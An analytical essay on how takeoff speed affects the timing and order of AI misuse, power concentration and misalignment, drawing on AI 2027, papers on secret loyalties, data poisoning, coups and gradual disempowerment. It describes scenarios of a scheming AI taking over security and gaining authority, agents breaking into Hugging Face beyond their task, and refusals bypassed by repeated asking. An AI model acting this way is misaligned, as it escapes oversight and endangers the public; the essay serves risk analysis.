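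| November 2027 (slowdown ending) | Some of those in charge of the AI fantasise about taking over the world | Power concentration | 2 |
| December 2027 (race ending) | Humans have their last plausible chance of keeping control | Misalignment | 3, counted from September |

The first two episodes are more than a year apart, but by the autumn of 2027 the gaps have shrunk to a month or two. The discovery that Agent-4 is scheming comes nearly two years after the first AI that could help with a bioweapon, but only two months after the much more alarming test of July 2027. By November, the government has faced a serious form of all three dangers within four months.

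In the story, AI multiplies the pace of algorithmic research by 10 in June and by 50 in September. Better algorithms supply only about half of ordinary AI progress, and the other half, which comes from more computing power, does not speed up, so the overall pace is roughly 5 to 25 times normal. The two months from July to September therefore contain ten months to four years of progress at the normal pace. If it was ten months, these two dangers would have arrived close together even without an intelligence explosion.

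The dangers also make one another worse. After the theft, OpenBrain lets Agent-4 run its computer security, because the company fears Chinese spies and Agent-4 is its best hacker. This puts a misaligned system in charge of the defences that might contain it. When the evidence against Agent-4 comes out, DeepCent is two months behind, and in the race ending the committee votes 6–4 to carry on for fear of losing the lead. The lack of misuse also makes people less cautious. Agent-3-mini resists attempts to trick it and stays on OpenBrain's servers, so no terrorist attack follows. People later remember the bioweapon warnings as false alarms and take the warnings about Agent-5 less seriously.

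In the slowdown ending, the committee votes the other way, and researchers switch to a less capable system whose written reasoning they can follow. OpenBrain loses its lead over DeepCent because of the pause. To protect OpenBrain's position, the President uses emergency powers to shut down the five next-largest American projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world total from 20 to 50 percent. A committee of company heads and officials now directs nearly all advanced AI in the country. The authors told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that this committee controls the AIs in the slowdown ending and that nobody controls them in the other ending.

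*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns about the same trade-off. Merging AI projects reduces the pressure to cut corners on safety but makes it easier for a few people to seize power. When the dangers are years apart, a government can merge the projects first and then build checks on the merged project. In *AI 2027*, the temptation to abuse the merged project appears in the same month as the merger. A few executives could secretly train the AI to be loyal to them, and have it train its successors the same way, until systems loyal to them ran the army. The switch to readable reasoning is especially valuable when there is no time to build separate defences against misalignment and a power grab, because researchers looking for a misaligned AI's plans would also find hidden loyalties.

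The story's pace was a writing choice, so its short gaps are not evidence that real gaps would be short. Having one clear leader was also a choice. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario from the same group, the AI Futures Project, begins 2027 with a four-way race that includes three dominant American companies. Close competitors would make it harder for any one of them to gain unchecked power, but they would not delay misuse or misalignment and might make both worse.

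Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reports that some of the authors now recommend spreading development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, which they argue would reduce the dangers of lost control and concentrated power. If the story ran five times slower, the four months from July to November would become 20, still too short for the illustrative law on military AI, which takes two years to prepare. If it ran ten times slower, they would become 40, which is long enough. This assumes that every event in the story slows down equally, but elections and committee votes would not.

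### Would general superintelligence come first?

Chan and colleagues raise several objections to their own argument, including that AI may become superhuman in narrow fields first, which would give society longer to respond. That seems likely to some extent, but they expect AI research to be one of those early fields. It is mostly digital, it has clear measures of progress, and AI companies have the data and a strong reason to automate it. A system that was superhuman at AI research and mediocre at politics could still produce a successor that was good at politics a few months later. The objection is stronger for fields such as biology that depend on slow experiments.

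AI might also speed up safety research, but people would still have to check the results. In *AI 2027*, people need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one. If they need three, after a month they have checked ten days of its work and have twenty left. They can have another AI check the work, but then they have to trust that one. Chan and colleagues describe reliable oversight by AI as an unsolved problem.

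### From intelligence to power

A different objection is that a very intelligent system may still lack the knowledge and authority to do much harm. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, lists conditions that together would produce a fast catastrophe: a superintelligent system exists, it has or can quickly get the knowledge it needs, it quickly turns that knowledge into control (the set of actions that its tools, access and permissions allow), its knowledge and control are together enough for a catastrophe, and it soon uses them to cause one. A delay in meeting any of these conditions would delay the catastrophe.

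Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu, thinks knowledge is often the slow link, because even a brilliant scientist has to wait for experiments. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it only in 2012. A simple model shows how much intelligence could help. Let β be the probability that a researcher picks the best available idea to test. Otherwise the researcher picks at random, and a fraction p of the ideas are useful. The probability of testing a useful idea is then

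β + (1 − β) × p.

If β is 0.9 for a superintelligence and 0.1 for an ordinary researcher, and one idea in ten is useful, the probabilities are 0.91 and 0.19, so the superintelligence makes discoveries 4.8 times as fast. Its advantage grows as useful ideas become rarer, but never exceeds nine times (0.9 divided by 0.1). In Luuk's simulations, physical tests take 100 times as long as digital ones. Even a researcher who always chose the best idea needed 902 units of time to finish in the physical setting, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. Adding ten steps that required slow authorisation cut the superintelligence's advantage in the digital setting from 8.6 times to 2.8.

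These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The ninefold limit comes from the two values of β. The simulated researchers test one idea at a time, and they never design quicker tests, however intelligent they are. Millions of AI researchers could run many tests at once, although some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Luuk presents the simulations as an illustration and accepts that the argument is weak in purely digital fields, where tests are fast. AI software research is largely digital, so the model is only weak evidence against a software-driven takeoff. It is more relevant to what the resulting AI could do in the physical world.

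Luuk also calls a takeoff "fast" only if it takes minutes to a couple of weeks, and "slow" if it takes months to years. The four months from July to November in *AI 2027* would be slow by this definition, but they are far too short for most laws or vaccine programmes. The dangers could therefore come too close together for society to handle, even if Luuk is right that no catastrophe will happen within two weeks.

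The objection is strongest when applied to each danger separately. Someone planning a bioweapon attack might find enough knowledge in published papers to skip the slow experiments. A president planning a coup already has much control, and Luuk notes that leaders of ordinary ability have done enormous harm after inheriting an autocratic state. A misaligned AI starts with neither an army nor legal authority, and would have to obtain them through institutions that can require several people's approval. Slow steps would therefore delay an AI takeover the most. Misuse and power concentration could still arrive together, with misalignment following months or years later.

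*AI 2027* suggests how an AI could gain control without fighting for it. By September 2027, Agent-4 runs OpenBrain's security. In November, the committee gives Agent-5 more autonomy because it promises victory over China, and by December it is advising senior politicians and generals. Each step looks useful to the people who approve it. Luuk's safeguards would interrupt this if people kept them, but Luuk acknowledges companies have commercial reasons to remove approvals that slow them down. Governments might take longer to give AI authority than they do in the story, where procurement rules are still delaying the Pentagon's use of AI in late 2026.

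Physical delays remain even after the AI has control, which is why the AI in the race ending does not kill people until mid-2030. The two and a half years after December 2027 would be long enough to pass a law or manufacture a vaccine, but by then the officials who could order either are taking their advice from the AI.

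## The view that the risks overlap at any speed

The gradual and software-driven views disagree about how much time separates the dangers, but both assume that each danger arrives at a definite level of AI ability. Other researchers doubt that distinct stages would appear even in a slow takeoff, because old dangers remain when new ones arrive and the dangers make one another worse. Some losses of control may also build up through ordinary use of AI, without a clear beginning.

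### Old dangers remain

An AI that can help with a coup can still help with a bioweapon. The table gives invented yearly chances of catastrophe from each source during a ten-year takeoff. The risk from misuse stays at 1 percent while the other two risks grow. The totals leave out the small chance of two catastrophes in one year.

| Year | Misuse | Power concentration | Misalignment | Total | Misuse as a share of the total |
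| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 83% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 50% |
| 7 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 25% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 2.5% | 4.5% | 8.0% | 13% |

Misuse goes from most of the danger to an eighth of it, although an attack is as likely in year 10 as in year 1. Misuse stops being the dominant risk only because the other risks grow. Over the decade, it has a 9.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and nearly half of that chance falls in the last five years, when misuse no longer makes up most of the danger.

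Keeping the misuse risk at 1 percent might also take constant work. Suppose a government moved its biodefense staff to alignment in year 10, and the misuse risk rose to 3 percent. The move would have to cut the misalignment risk from 4.5 to 2.5 percent to keep the total risk from rising.

Some kinds of misuse may become less dangerous over time. On Windows on Theory, Barak predicts that AI will eventually help defenders more than attackers in computer security. If programming becomes almost free, companies can fix bugs without giving up new features, and even a small charity can have AI security staff on duty all night. He is less sure about biological weapons. Because freely downloadable models keep improving, he sees a model's refusal to answer dangerous questions as a way to allow time to build better defences, such as early detection of new viruses. Technology may also create new weapons.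 *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions drone swarms and nanotechnology, so misuse could have several danger thresholds, some of them later than the threshold for a coup.

Expert opinion fits this picture of many simultaneous dangers. Experts surveyed for MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* put the likelihood of catastrophic harm above 10 percent for several risks, even if governments and companies take cost-effective precautions. These included weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous AI capabilities, and the centralisation of power. The figure was above 5 percent for all 24 risks in the survey. But the survey counted a financial loss of 100 billion dollars as catastrophic, so its results are weak evidence about when the worst outcomes become possible.

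### How one danger leads to another

The table lists the three risks separately, but one can increase another. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the example of a company that saves money on information security, perhaps because it is racing competitors. Someone leaks one of its AI systems, which reaches people who want to do harm. Racing can also worsen misalignment, because it leaves developers less time to test their systems. Grey and Segerie cite a review of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which did not fit neatly into any one category.

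Secret loyalties are the clearest case of overlap between misalignment and power concentration. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, calls a model secretly loyal if it advances the interests of a particular person or group without its operators, auditors or users knowing. Suppose the head of an AI company secretly trains a model to favour him in any struggle for power. The model obeys him, but the public and most of his staff would consider it misaligned, because it hides its aims and works against the people it is supposed to serve. Whether this counts as misalignment or power concentration depends on whether "the developer" means the company or its head.

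According to the same paper, researchers can already train secret loyalties into open-weight models, and auditors who see only the models' answers may miss them. The paper also cites a widely available model that systematically looked up one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This shows that a model can favour one person without telling its users, though doing so is far from helping someone seize power.

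An outsider could also plant a loyalty in a model. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, considers attackers who slip harmful material into a model's training data. The attacker might be a foreign government, an employee, a misaligned AI system or some combination. Tampering with training, which already involves both misuse and misalignment, could therefore also lead to a coup.

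This overlap helps defenders somewhat. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that a misaligned model inside a government agency can be "functionally indistinguishable" from a disloyal employee, and recommends adapting the continuous monitoring that agencies already use for staff. This monitoring could also catch secret loyalties, as could the readable reasoning in *AI 2027*. With a secret loyalty, investigators can also look for a specific beneficiary, which accidental misalignment lacks.

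### Defences that move the danger elsewhere

A defence against one danger can increase another. Barak describes a trade-off between control and distribution. Letting only governments and trusted companies use the most advanced models keeps those models away from terrorists, but it gives a few people abilities that nobody else can match. Wide access spreads those abilities but makes misuse easier. Barak prefers narrow restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks.

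Privacy involves a similar choice. If an AI company keeps no records of its users' conversations, a government cannot search them for dissidents, but the company cannot search them for someone designing a virus either. Barak suggests that AI monitors, but not humans, could read the records under strict rules about what the monitors may report. People would then have to trust the monitors, so this defence against misuse depends on progress in preventing misalignment.

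Developers could also train AI to refuse to take part in a power grab. To refuse reliably, a model would have to decide for itself when an order was illegitimate, and perhaps leak secrets to stop it. Barak does not want AI to have that much autonomy, and he doubts that a model would judge well, since a system on a classified network cannot go home, talk to a neighbour or read the news. He would rather give legislators, courts and journalists powerful AI of their own so they can monitor the government.

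Pausing AI development also has side effects. Intrusive inspections could concentrate power in whoever runs them, and a pause might protect the leading companies from competition, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entrenched the countries that already had the bomb. These effects depend on how the pause is designed, and Barak was pleasantly surprised that a plan from the AI Futures Project, *AI 2040 Plan A*, called for open research and wide access to AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a similar tradeoff, in which granting AI systems legal rights might give them less reason to seize power but could also rule out some methods of aligning them.

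### The "hot mess"

Barak guesses that if the transition to advanced AI goes badly, no single event or danger will be to blame. He calls this outcome a "hot mess" and compares it to the First World War, which grew into a four-year global conflict that none of the countries involved had intended.

He sketches one way it could happen. People blame AI for heavy job losses and turn against it, which slows data centre construction. Computing power runs short, and AI companies reserve it for their richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The US government panics and keeps all new models from the public, so that only AI companies and national security agencies can use them. China stops releasing open models and starts a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary military advantage and is tempted to strike first.

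Nothing in this story is a catastrophe until the war. The attack is limited, and the AI systems never take over, although a few act outside their laboratories without permission. The government's restrictions are an attempt to improve safety. Someone watching three separate danger thresholds might not see any of them crossed.

Crises can be much more likely to happen together when one raises the chance of another. Suppose that mass unemployment, a terrorist attack and an arms race each have a 20 percent chance of happening in a decade, and that a country can cope with any two of them but not all three. If the crises are independent, the chance of all three is 0.8 percent. If unemployment instead raises the chance of an attack to 60 percent, and the two together raise the chance of an arms race to 60 percent, the chance of all three is 7.2 percent, nine times as high.

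Barak's guess is hard to test because he defines the hot mess as a catch-all for combinations of the other dangers and for everything they leave out. A category that broad will get a large share of the probability. His story is more useful as a warning about policy, since the most damaging step in it is a hurried response to misuse.

### Losing control through ordinary use

Some kinds of loss of control have no threshold. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano describes AI systems that become very good at pursuing whatever people can measure. A police force wants less crime, but it can only measure reported crime and how safe people feel. An AI that improves those numbers might prevent crimes at first, but later it may suppress complaints and hide evidence of police failures because that is easier. AI systems that pursue company profits or voter satisfaction could go wrong in the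 same way.

For a while, people would notice such problems and choose better measures. As the systems grew more complicated, people would need AI to find and fix the problems, and that AI would also be pursuing something measurable. Meanwhile, people might be getting richer, so experts could reasonably disagree about whether anything was wrong. Christiano thinks there may be no single moment when everyone agrees that society has gone off course.

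This gradual loss could end in a sudden takeover. Some AI systems might seek influence for its own sake and behave well as long as that earns them more of it. They would lose that reason to behave once society depended so heavily on automation that it could not recover from many failures at once. Christiano expects the takeover to come during some other emergency, such as a war or a serious cyberattack. An act of misuse that society would otherwise have survived could therefore set off an AI takeover.

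A slow takeoff gives this process more time. If takeoff were fast enough, Christiano would expect something closer to the usual picture of a sudden takeover, because AI would have spread less widely beforehand. The same basic problems would occur inside an AI company.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control even if AI systems do not seek power. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people. Payments for labour make up about 60 percent of American GDP and consumer spending about 70 percent, so companies need people to do the work and buy the products. Governments need people's taxes and the cooperation of officials and soldiers, and AI could supply both. The paper compares the result to states funded by oil revenue, whose rulers can be less attentive to their citizens.

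Each step towards this outcome can make sense to the people taking it. A company that insists on human managers may lose to one that does not, and an automated tax office might be faster and less corrupt. If labour's share of the economy fell from 60 percent by two percentage points a year, it would reach zero in 30 years, and no single year would stand out as the one in which people lost control.

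Kulveit and colleagues describe how attempts to fix the problem in the economy can also shift it to the government. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy what they need, but they depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes. This would also make a coup easier, because citizens would no longer have labor to withhold in a general strike.

This transfer of power doesn't fit easily into a sequence, because it could begin before AI can help with a bioweapon and still be under way when AI becomes able to take over by force. Nobody has to plan it, and each AI system may do exactly what its owner wants. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) makes a related distinction between abrupt, "decisive" catastrophes and "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption interact until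 society can no longer recover.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts describe only the feedback that makes matters worse. Societies also contain conflict, and people who see their position slipping will organise against it. Barak similarly thinks that widespread economic pain would force a democratic government to act. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, which would make resistance harder.

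Resistance makes a smooth slide into powerlessness less likely, but it does not necessarily restore an orderly sequence. Jedlička compares the situation to a bank run, in which customers who believe a bank will fail can make it fail. Similarly, the expectation of superintelligence could cause serious upheaval before superintelligence exists. If a government imposed emergency rule because it feared a rival's AI, it would concentrate power even if the rival's AI did not work.

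### A century of technology in a decade

A gradual takeoff might also be too fast for institutions. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress within ten years even if AI research never feeds on itself. They use a standard model from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β).

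S is the amount of research effort, A is the level of technology, and α is a constant. They set λ at 0.75 because researchers sometimes duplicate each other's work, so 100 times as many researchers make progress only about 32 times as fast. They set β at 2.4 because ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If research effort grows by 4 percent a year, roughly its average over most of the past century, technology in this model improves by 1.25 percent a year.

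Fitting a century of progress into a decade means improving ten times as fast, at 12.5 percent a year. Reaching that pace at once takes about 21.5 times as much research effort, since 21.5^0.75 is about 10. Sustaining it takes 40 percent more effort every year, which multiplies effort by another factor of 29 over the decade. Research effort therefore has to grow about 620-fold in total.

MacAskill and Moorhouse then consider a conservative scenario in which AI has just matched the combined research effort of all humans, and limits on electricity prevent training runs from growing further. Each year, algorithms still become 2.5 times as efficient and the computing power available for running AI doubles. AI research effort therefore grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in ten years. This is so far above 620 that the model gives roughly 300 years' worth of progress. Elsewhere, the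 paper puts the growth in this scenario at ten-billion-fold, which does not match these rates, but its conclusion holds with the smaller number.

The decade in question begins only after AI matches human researchers, and possibly a few years later. The model also depends on the assumptions that AI can replace human thinking in research and that research mostly needs thinking. To allow for equipment and physical experiments, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required growth to 10,000-fold, which is still only a thousandth of the growth they project. They add that the average could rise even if some fields made no progress.

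Their case is much weaker if progress has to wait for experiments that researchers can only run one after another. In a version of the model they discuss in a footnote, each tenfold increase in effort adds a fixed amount to the pace of progress instead of multiplying it. A ten-million-fold increase then raises yearly progress from 1.5 percent to 19.6 percent, more than the 15 percent they need. But effort reaches that level only at the end of the decade, so yearly progress averages about 10.6 percent. That gives about 70 years' worth of progress instead of 100, and less if ideas also get harder to find.

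Even 70 years' worth of technological change in a decade would put great pressure on governments. A law that took two years to prepare would come into force after 14 years' worth of change at the ordinary pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate a tenfold speedup by compressing the history of the past century. In their compressed timeline, the first atomic test comes only about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

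In this scenario, AI itself improves more slowly than it does now, so the pace multiplier is below 1. Thresholds that depend only on AI ability would be further apart than at today's pace, while new weapons and surveillance tools would arrive several times faster than usual. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about slow adoption partly answers this for medicines and factories, but they acknowledge that misuse is an exception.

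### Whether one danger can still come first

People who believe in stages can accept much of this and still defend their approach, because even when dangers overlap, one more researcher can reduce risk more by working on one than on another. In year 1 of the table, cutting misuse by a tenth removes 0.1 percentage points of risk, while cutting misalignment by a tenth removes only 0.01. In year 10, the same cut in misalignment removes 0.45 points. It would make sense to move researchers from misuse to misalignment during the decade, even though the risk from misuse had not fallen.

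That calculation also depends on how much it costs to reduce each risk. Suppose that in year 10 a new rule on screening DNA orders would halve the misuse risk, removing 0.5 points, while spending the same money on misalignment would cut that risk by only 5 percent, or about 0.2 points. The screening rule would be the better use of the money, even though the misalignment risk is more than four times as large.

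The comparison can also include side effects, which may strengthen the case for changing course over time. Suppose that restricting access to advanced models cuts misuse by 40 percent but increases the risk of power concentration by 25 percent. In year 1, this removes 0.4 points of risk and adds only 0.025. In year 7 it still removes 0.4 points but adds 0.5, so the policy now does more harm than good. A government that thought in stages would know to loosen the restrictions before then, though the companies and officials who benefited from them might object.

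The reply is weakest for slow losses of control. If planners rank dangers by the chance of catastrophe this year, gradual disempowerment may come last every year and never get attention, even as people lose the influence they would need to reverse it. To avoid this, planners would have to count how this year's work affects the risk in later years.

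## Whether speed changes the order of the risks as well as their spacing

Even if the dangers overlap, one of them becomes feasible first. The usual order is misuse, then power concentration, then misalignment, because misuse requires the least from AI and misalignment the most. If these requirements alone determine the order, takeoff speed cannot change it, and a higher pace multiplier only shortens the gaps.

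Speed can change the order if a danger also has to wait for something that AI research does not accelerate. Terrorists may have to wait for a model they can download, and a president may have to wait for the army to install AI. Let G be a danger's distance from the present in years of progress at the reference pace, s the pace multiplier, and D the extra wait in calendar time. Then

arrival time = G / s + D.

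At low speeds, the order depends mostly on G. As s rises, G / s shrinks towards zero and D matters more, so a danger that needs more capable AI but has less else to wait for can arrive before the others.

*Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay about the newly founded OpenAI, made an early version of this point. If AI improves slowly, the world will probably have many AI systems of similar ability, which people can adjust until the systems cooperate, and the main worry is who controls them. In a sudden takeoff, the worry is whether anyone can control the AI.

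### Why a coup may need less capable AI than a takeover

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that human power grabs seem likely to come before an AI takeover, because AI systems could seize power more easily if they were helping willing people who were already powerful. Plotters could therefore succeed with AI of intermediate ability. A more capable AI built later could not easily restore the balance, because the plotters would control it.

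It is hard to dispute that a coup requires no more capable AI than a takeover does, provided the AI obeys, because whatever an AI could do alone, it could also do with a president's help. But the argument doesn't show how far apart the two capability thresholds are. A misaligned AI might also get human help by deceiving or paying people, which would bring the thresholds closer together.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains how AI could remove the need for human cooperation. Suppose a plot depends on 40 officers and officials, each of whom is 95 percent likely to go along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is 13 percent. If AI does the work of 36 of them, the chance rises to 81 percent. One refusal would not always stop a coup, but it can encourage others to refuse.

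The simplest method is for a head of state or military commander to replace staff with AI that obeys only him. This takes time, and other people can see it happening. He needs the authority to make the change, and a legislature or court could object before he finishes.

Secret loyalties would let a company head prepare without that authority. If an army bought his model believing it was neutral, the army would do the slowest part of the preparation for him. He could also start preparing before any AI was capable of a coup, so a secret loyalty could make D much shorter.

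Exclusive access could make it shorter still. If only a few people have an AI far better than any human at hacking, strategy or weapons design, they may not need to install it anywhere before using it against the government. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with privileged or secret access could use targeted persuasion on key decision-makers. This route fits a software-driven takeoff best, since a single company may control the newest systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a company at the frontier could build an automated army from scratch, but that would take factories as well as software.

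### When the plotters' AI stops obeying

All of this assumes that the AI does what the plotters want. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject that assumption for sufficiently advanced systems. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they argue in their book that people who build superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it. Daniel Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he expects a handful of AI minds could end up deciding almost everything, and that nobody can currently choose their values because alignment is unsolved.

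If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a coup is possible only while AI is capable enough to replace soldiers and officials but not yet beyond human control. MIRI, the research institute they lead, thinks AI is unlikely to stay at about the level of the best human scientists for long. The birth canal limited how large human brains could grow, whereas developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power just by connecting more chips.

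Suppose this period covers two years of progress at the reference pace, and plotters need six months to get AI into the army. They have 18 months to spare at the reference pace and none at four times that pace. At ten times the reference pace, the period lasts only 2.4 months, so by the time the plotters are ready, the newest AI could take over without them. They could use an older model, but might then face opponents with a better one.

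A misaligned system inside an AI company might not have to wait for an army. Chan and colleagues note that companies first use research-automating AI systems internally, where outsiders may not see them. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were internal systems acting outside their task, so misaligned behaviour has already appeared without a coup. But breaking into a company is very far from taking over a country, so the incident doesn't show which catastrophe will become feasible first.

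A coup could also turn into an AI takeover. Plotters who use AI to avoid relying on other people have few people left to check the AI. They have to trust it with weapons and administration, which a misaligned system would otherwise struggle to control. Easier coups make it less likely that nobody seizes power, but they might not reduce the chance of an AI takeover and could increase it.

If the AI wins and then hands power to the plotters, that is some evidence that it was obedient. Say they initially thought obedience was as likely as not, and that a misaligned AI would hand over power one time in five, in order to wait for a better opportunity. The probability that their AI is obedient is now

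0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 83 percent.

The new ruler would still have about a one-in-six chance of depending on an AI that meant to replace him.

Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book objects that their conclusion depends on three unsettled questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI is built. The last question matters most for the order of the risks. People could carry out a coup with weaker AI that still obeys them, even if superhuman AI would later escape everyone's control. Yudkowsky and Soares's view of superhuman AI is therefore compatible with MacAskill and Moorhouse's view of what comes first.

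The argument that coups would come first is strongest for a gradual takeoff, where plotters have years to use obedient AI. In a software-driven takeoff, it depends on whether plotters have prepared beforehand, for example by giving an AI a secret loyalty, or can act almost immediately.

### How far outsiders trail the frontier

Misuse requires less of AI than the other risks do, but a terrorist still has to get hold of a capable enough model and get past its safeguards. Getting past the safeguards is easy with a downloaded model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports little resistance from the open-weight models it tested. One model occasionally refused a hacking task, but asking a few more times got around this.

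How long outsiders wait for an unguarded model therefore depends largely on the open-weight lag, the time by which freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which no closed model was significantly better. The estimate rises to six months if the open model must score strictly higher than the closed model it is catching up with.

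The gap in scores also suggests a longer lag. Open models trailed by 8 points on Epoch AI's index of general ability. Epoch AI found that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024, so 8 points are about seven months of progress. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a newer estimate of 6 to 7 months for the lag in hacking.

Researchers disagree about whether the lag is growing. AISI put it at 4 to 7 months for hacking in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. But *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a widening gap across five fields. CAISI later judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, though still well behind the strongest closed American models.

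The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* finds that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise their scores on public tests. Epoch warns that its estimate may be too low because leading companies do not always release their best models.

### A worked example with a four-month lag

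Suppose the best closed model becomes able to help with a bioweapon in month 0, and open-weight models stay four months behind. As in the earlier example, AI able to carry out a coup requires three more years of progress. The table shows when each danger becomes feasible, assuming the plotters can act as soon as the AI is ready.

| Pace multiplier | Progress by which outsiders trail | Outsiders can get help with a bioweapon | Insiders can attempt a coup |
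| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 months | Month 4 | Month 36 |
| 2 | 8 months | Month 4 | Month 18 |
| 5 | 20 months | Month 4 | Month 7.2 |
| 10 | 40 months | Month 4 | Month 3.6 |
| 20 | 80 months | Month 4 | Month 1.8 |

The order reverses when the pace multiplier passes 9, which is 36 months divided by the four-month lag. With a seven-month lag, it would reverse at about 5. A misaligned system inside the company would benefit from the speedup without waiting for a public release, so an AI takeover could also become feasible before widespread misuse.

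A gap of 40 months of progress is large. A Lyptus Research study reported by The Decoder found that the length of hacking task AI can complete has been doubling every 5.7 months, and that open models trail the frontier by the same 5.7 months. Outsiders are about one doubling behind. If the frontier moved ten times faster and the lag stayed the same, they would be ten doublings behind, a gap of about a thousandfold. When outsiders' AI could complete hacking tasks that take a person three hours, the leading companies' AI could complete tasks that take a person about 3,000 hours.

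The gap would take time to reach that size. When the frontier speeds up tenfold, outsiders with a four-month lag start four months of progress behind. If they continue at the old pace, the gap grows by nine months of progress every month and reaches 40 months of progress after four months. Then the first of the faster improvements reach open models, which also begin to improve ten times as fast, and the gap stops growing. The lag therefore stays constant only if outsiders eventually match the frontier's pace.

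In the table's example, the coup comes first by only about 12 days at ten times the reference pace. If plotters needed a month to prepare, misuse would come first again. The reversal would also disappear if open-weight developers sped up slightly at the start. They begin four months of progress short of the original bioweapon threshold, so at 1.25 times the reference pace they would reach it in 3.2 months.

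The reversal is more likely to hold for misuse that requires more advanced AI. Suppose a new weapon requires AI that is one year of progress beyond the bioweapon threshold. Open-weight developers then have 16 months of progress to make, which takes them eight months at twice the reference pace. A frontier company moving at ten times the reference pace reaches the coup threshold in 3.6 months, so its insiders still have more than four months to prepare before outsiders can get AI help with the weapon.

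Outsiders would also keep whatever AI they already had when the acceleration began. Hackers are already using open models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reports that someone used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Because this kind of misuse is already happening, a later speedup cannot make it come after coups, but it could affect whether more destructive kinds that are not yet feasible come before or after them.

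### Copying, theft and insiders

The lag might shrink during a software-driven takeoff. If open-weight developers automated their research at the same time as the leaders and moved just as fast, they would stay four months of progress behind, and at ten times the reference pace they could make that much progress in 12 days. Misuse would then still come long before a coup. But many open-weight developers have fewer chips than the leading companies, which could make it harder to keep up.

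Followers can also train their own models on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. They can do this if a company sells access to its best AI, but not if it keeps that AI for internal research. Secrecy would therefore help a company hold back misuse, but it would also make it easier for the company's leaders to gain exclusive access.

Open-weight developers can also delay releasing their weights. In August 2026, Axios reported that Z.ai was giving GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners in controlled environments, but by mid-October Epoch AI counted it as the leading open-weight model for hacking. A two-month restriction matters little at the reference pace, but at ten times that pace it would hold outsiders back by 20 months of progress.

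Theft could remove the lag immediately. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that security experts at leading AI companies assume the Chinese Communist Party has probably already penetrated those companies and could take what it wanted. A state that stole a model would have good reasons to keep it secret, so the theft would create another contender for power without giving terrorists access. At ten times the reference pace, the stolen model would be ten months of progress out of date after one month, unless the thieves had enough chips to continue the research themselves.

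A public leak would pose a greater risk of misuse because anyone could copy the model, though many people would lack the computers to run it. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the performance of frontier models within a year, so an attacker working alone may have to wait longer than a well-funded group for similar capabilities.

Insider misuse could come before the other risks, because some employees of an AI company may be able to use its newest model without the usual safeguards and without waiting for a leak. However, few people have that access. If one person in ten million would attempt mass murder with AI, a model available to 100 million people would reach ten such people. A company with 5,000 employees would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of employing one. Insiders are perhaps more likely to want money or power than mass murder, and the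 most extreme form of that misuse would be a coup.

Theft and insiders make it hard to rule out early misuse, but they don't give dangerous AI to large numbers of people. When a software-driven takeoff starts before AI reaches a misuse threshold, the most likely result is that a few insiders or a foreign state get dangerous AI first and the general public gets it later.

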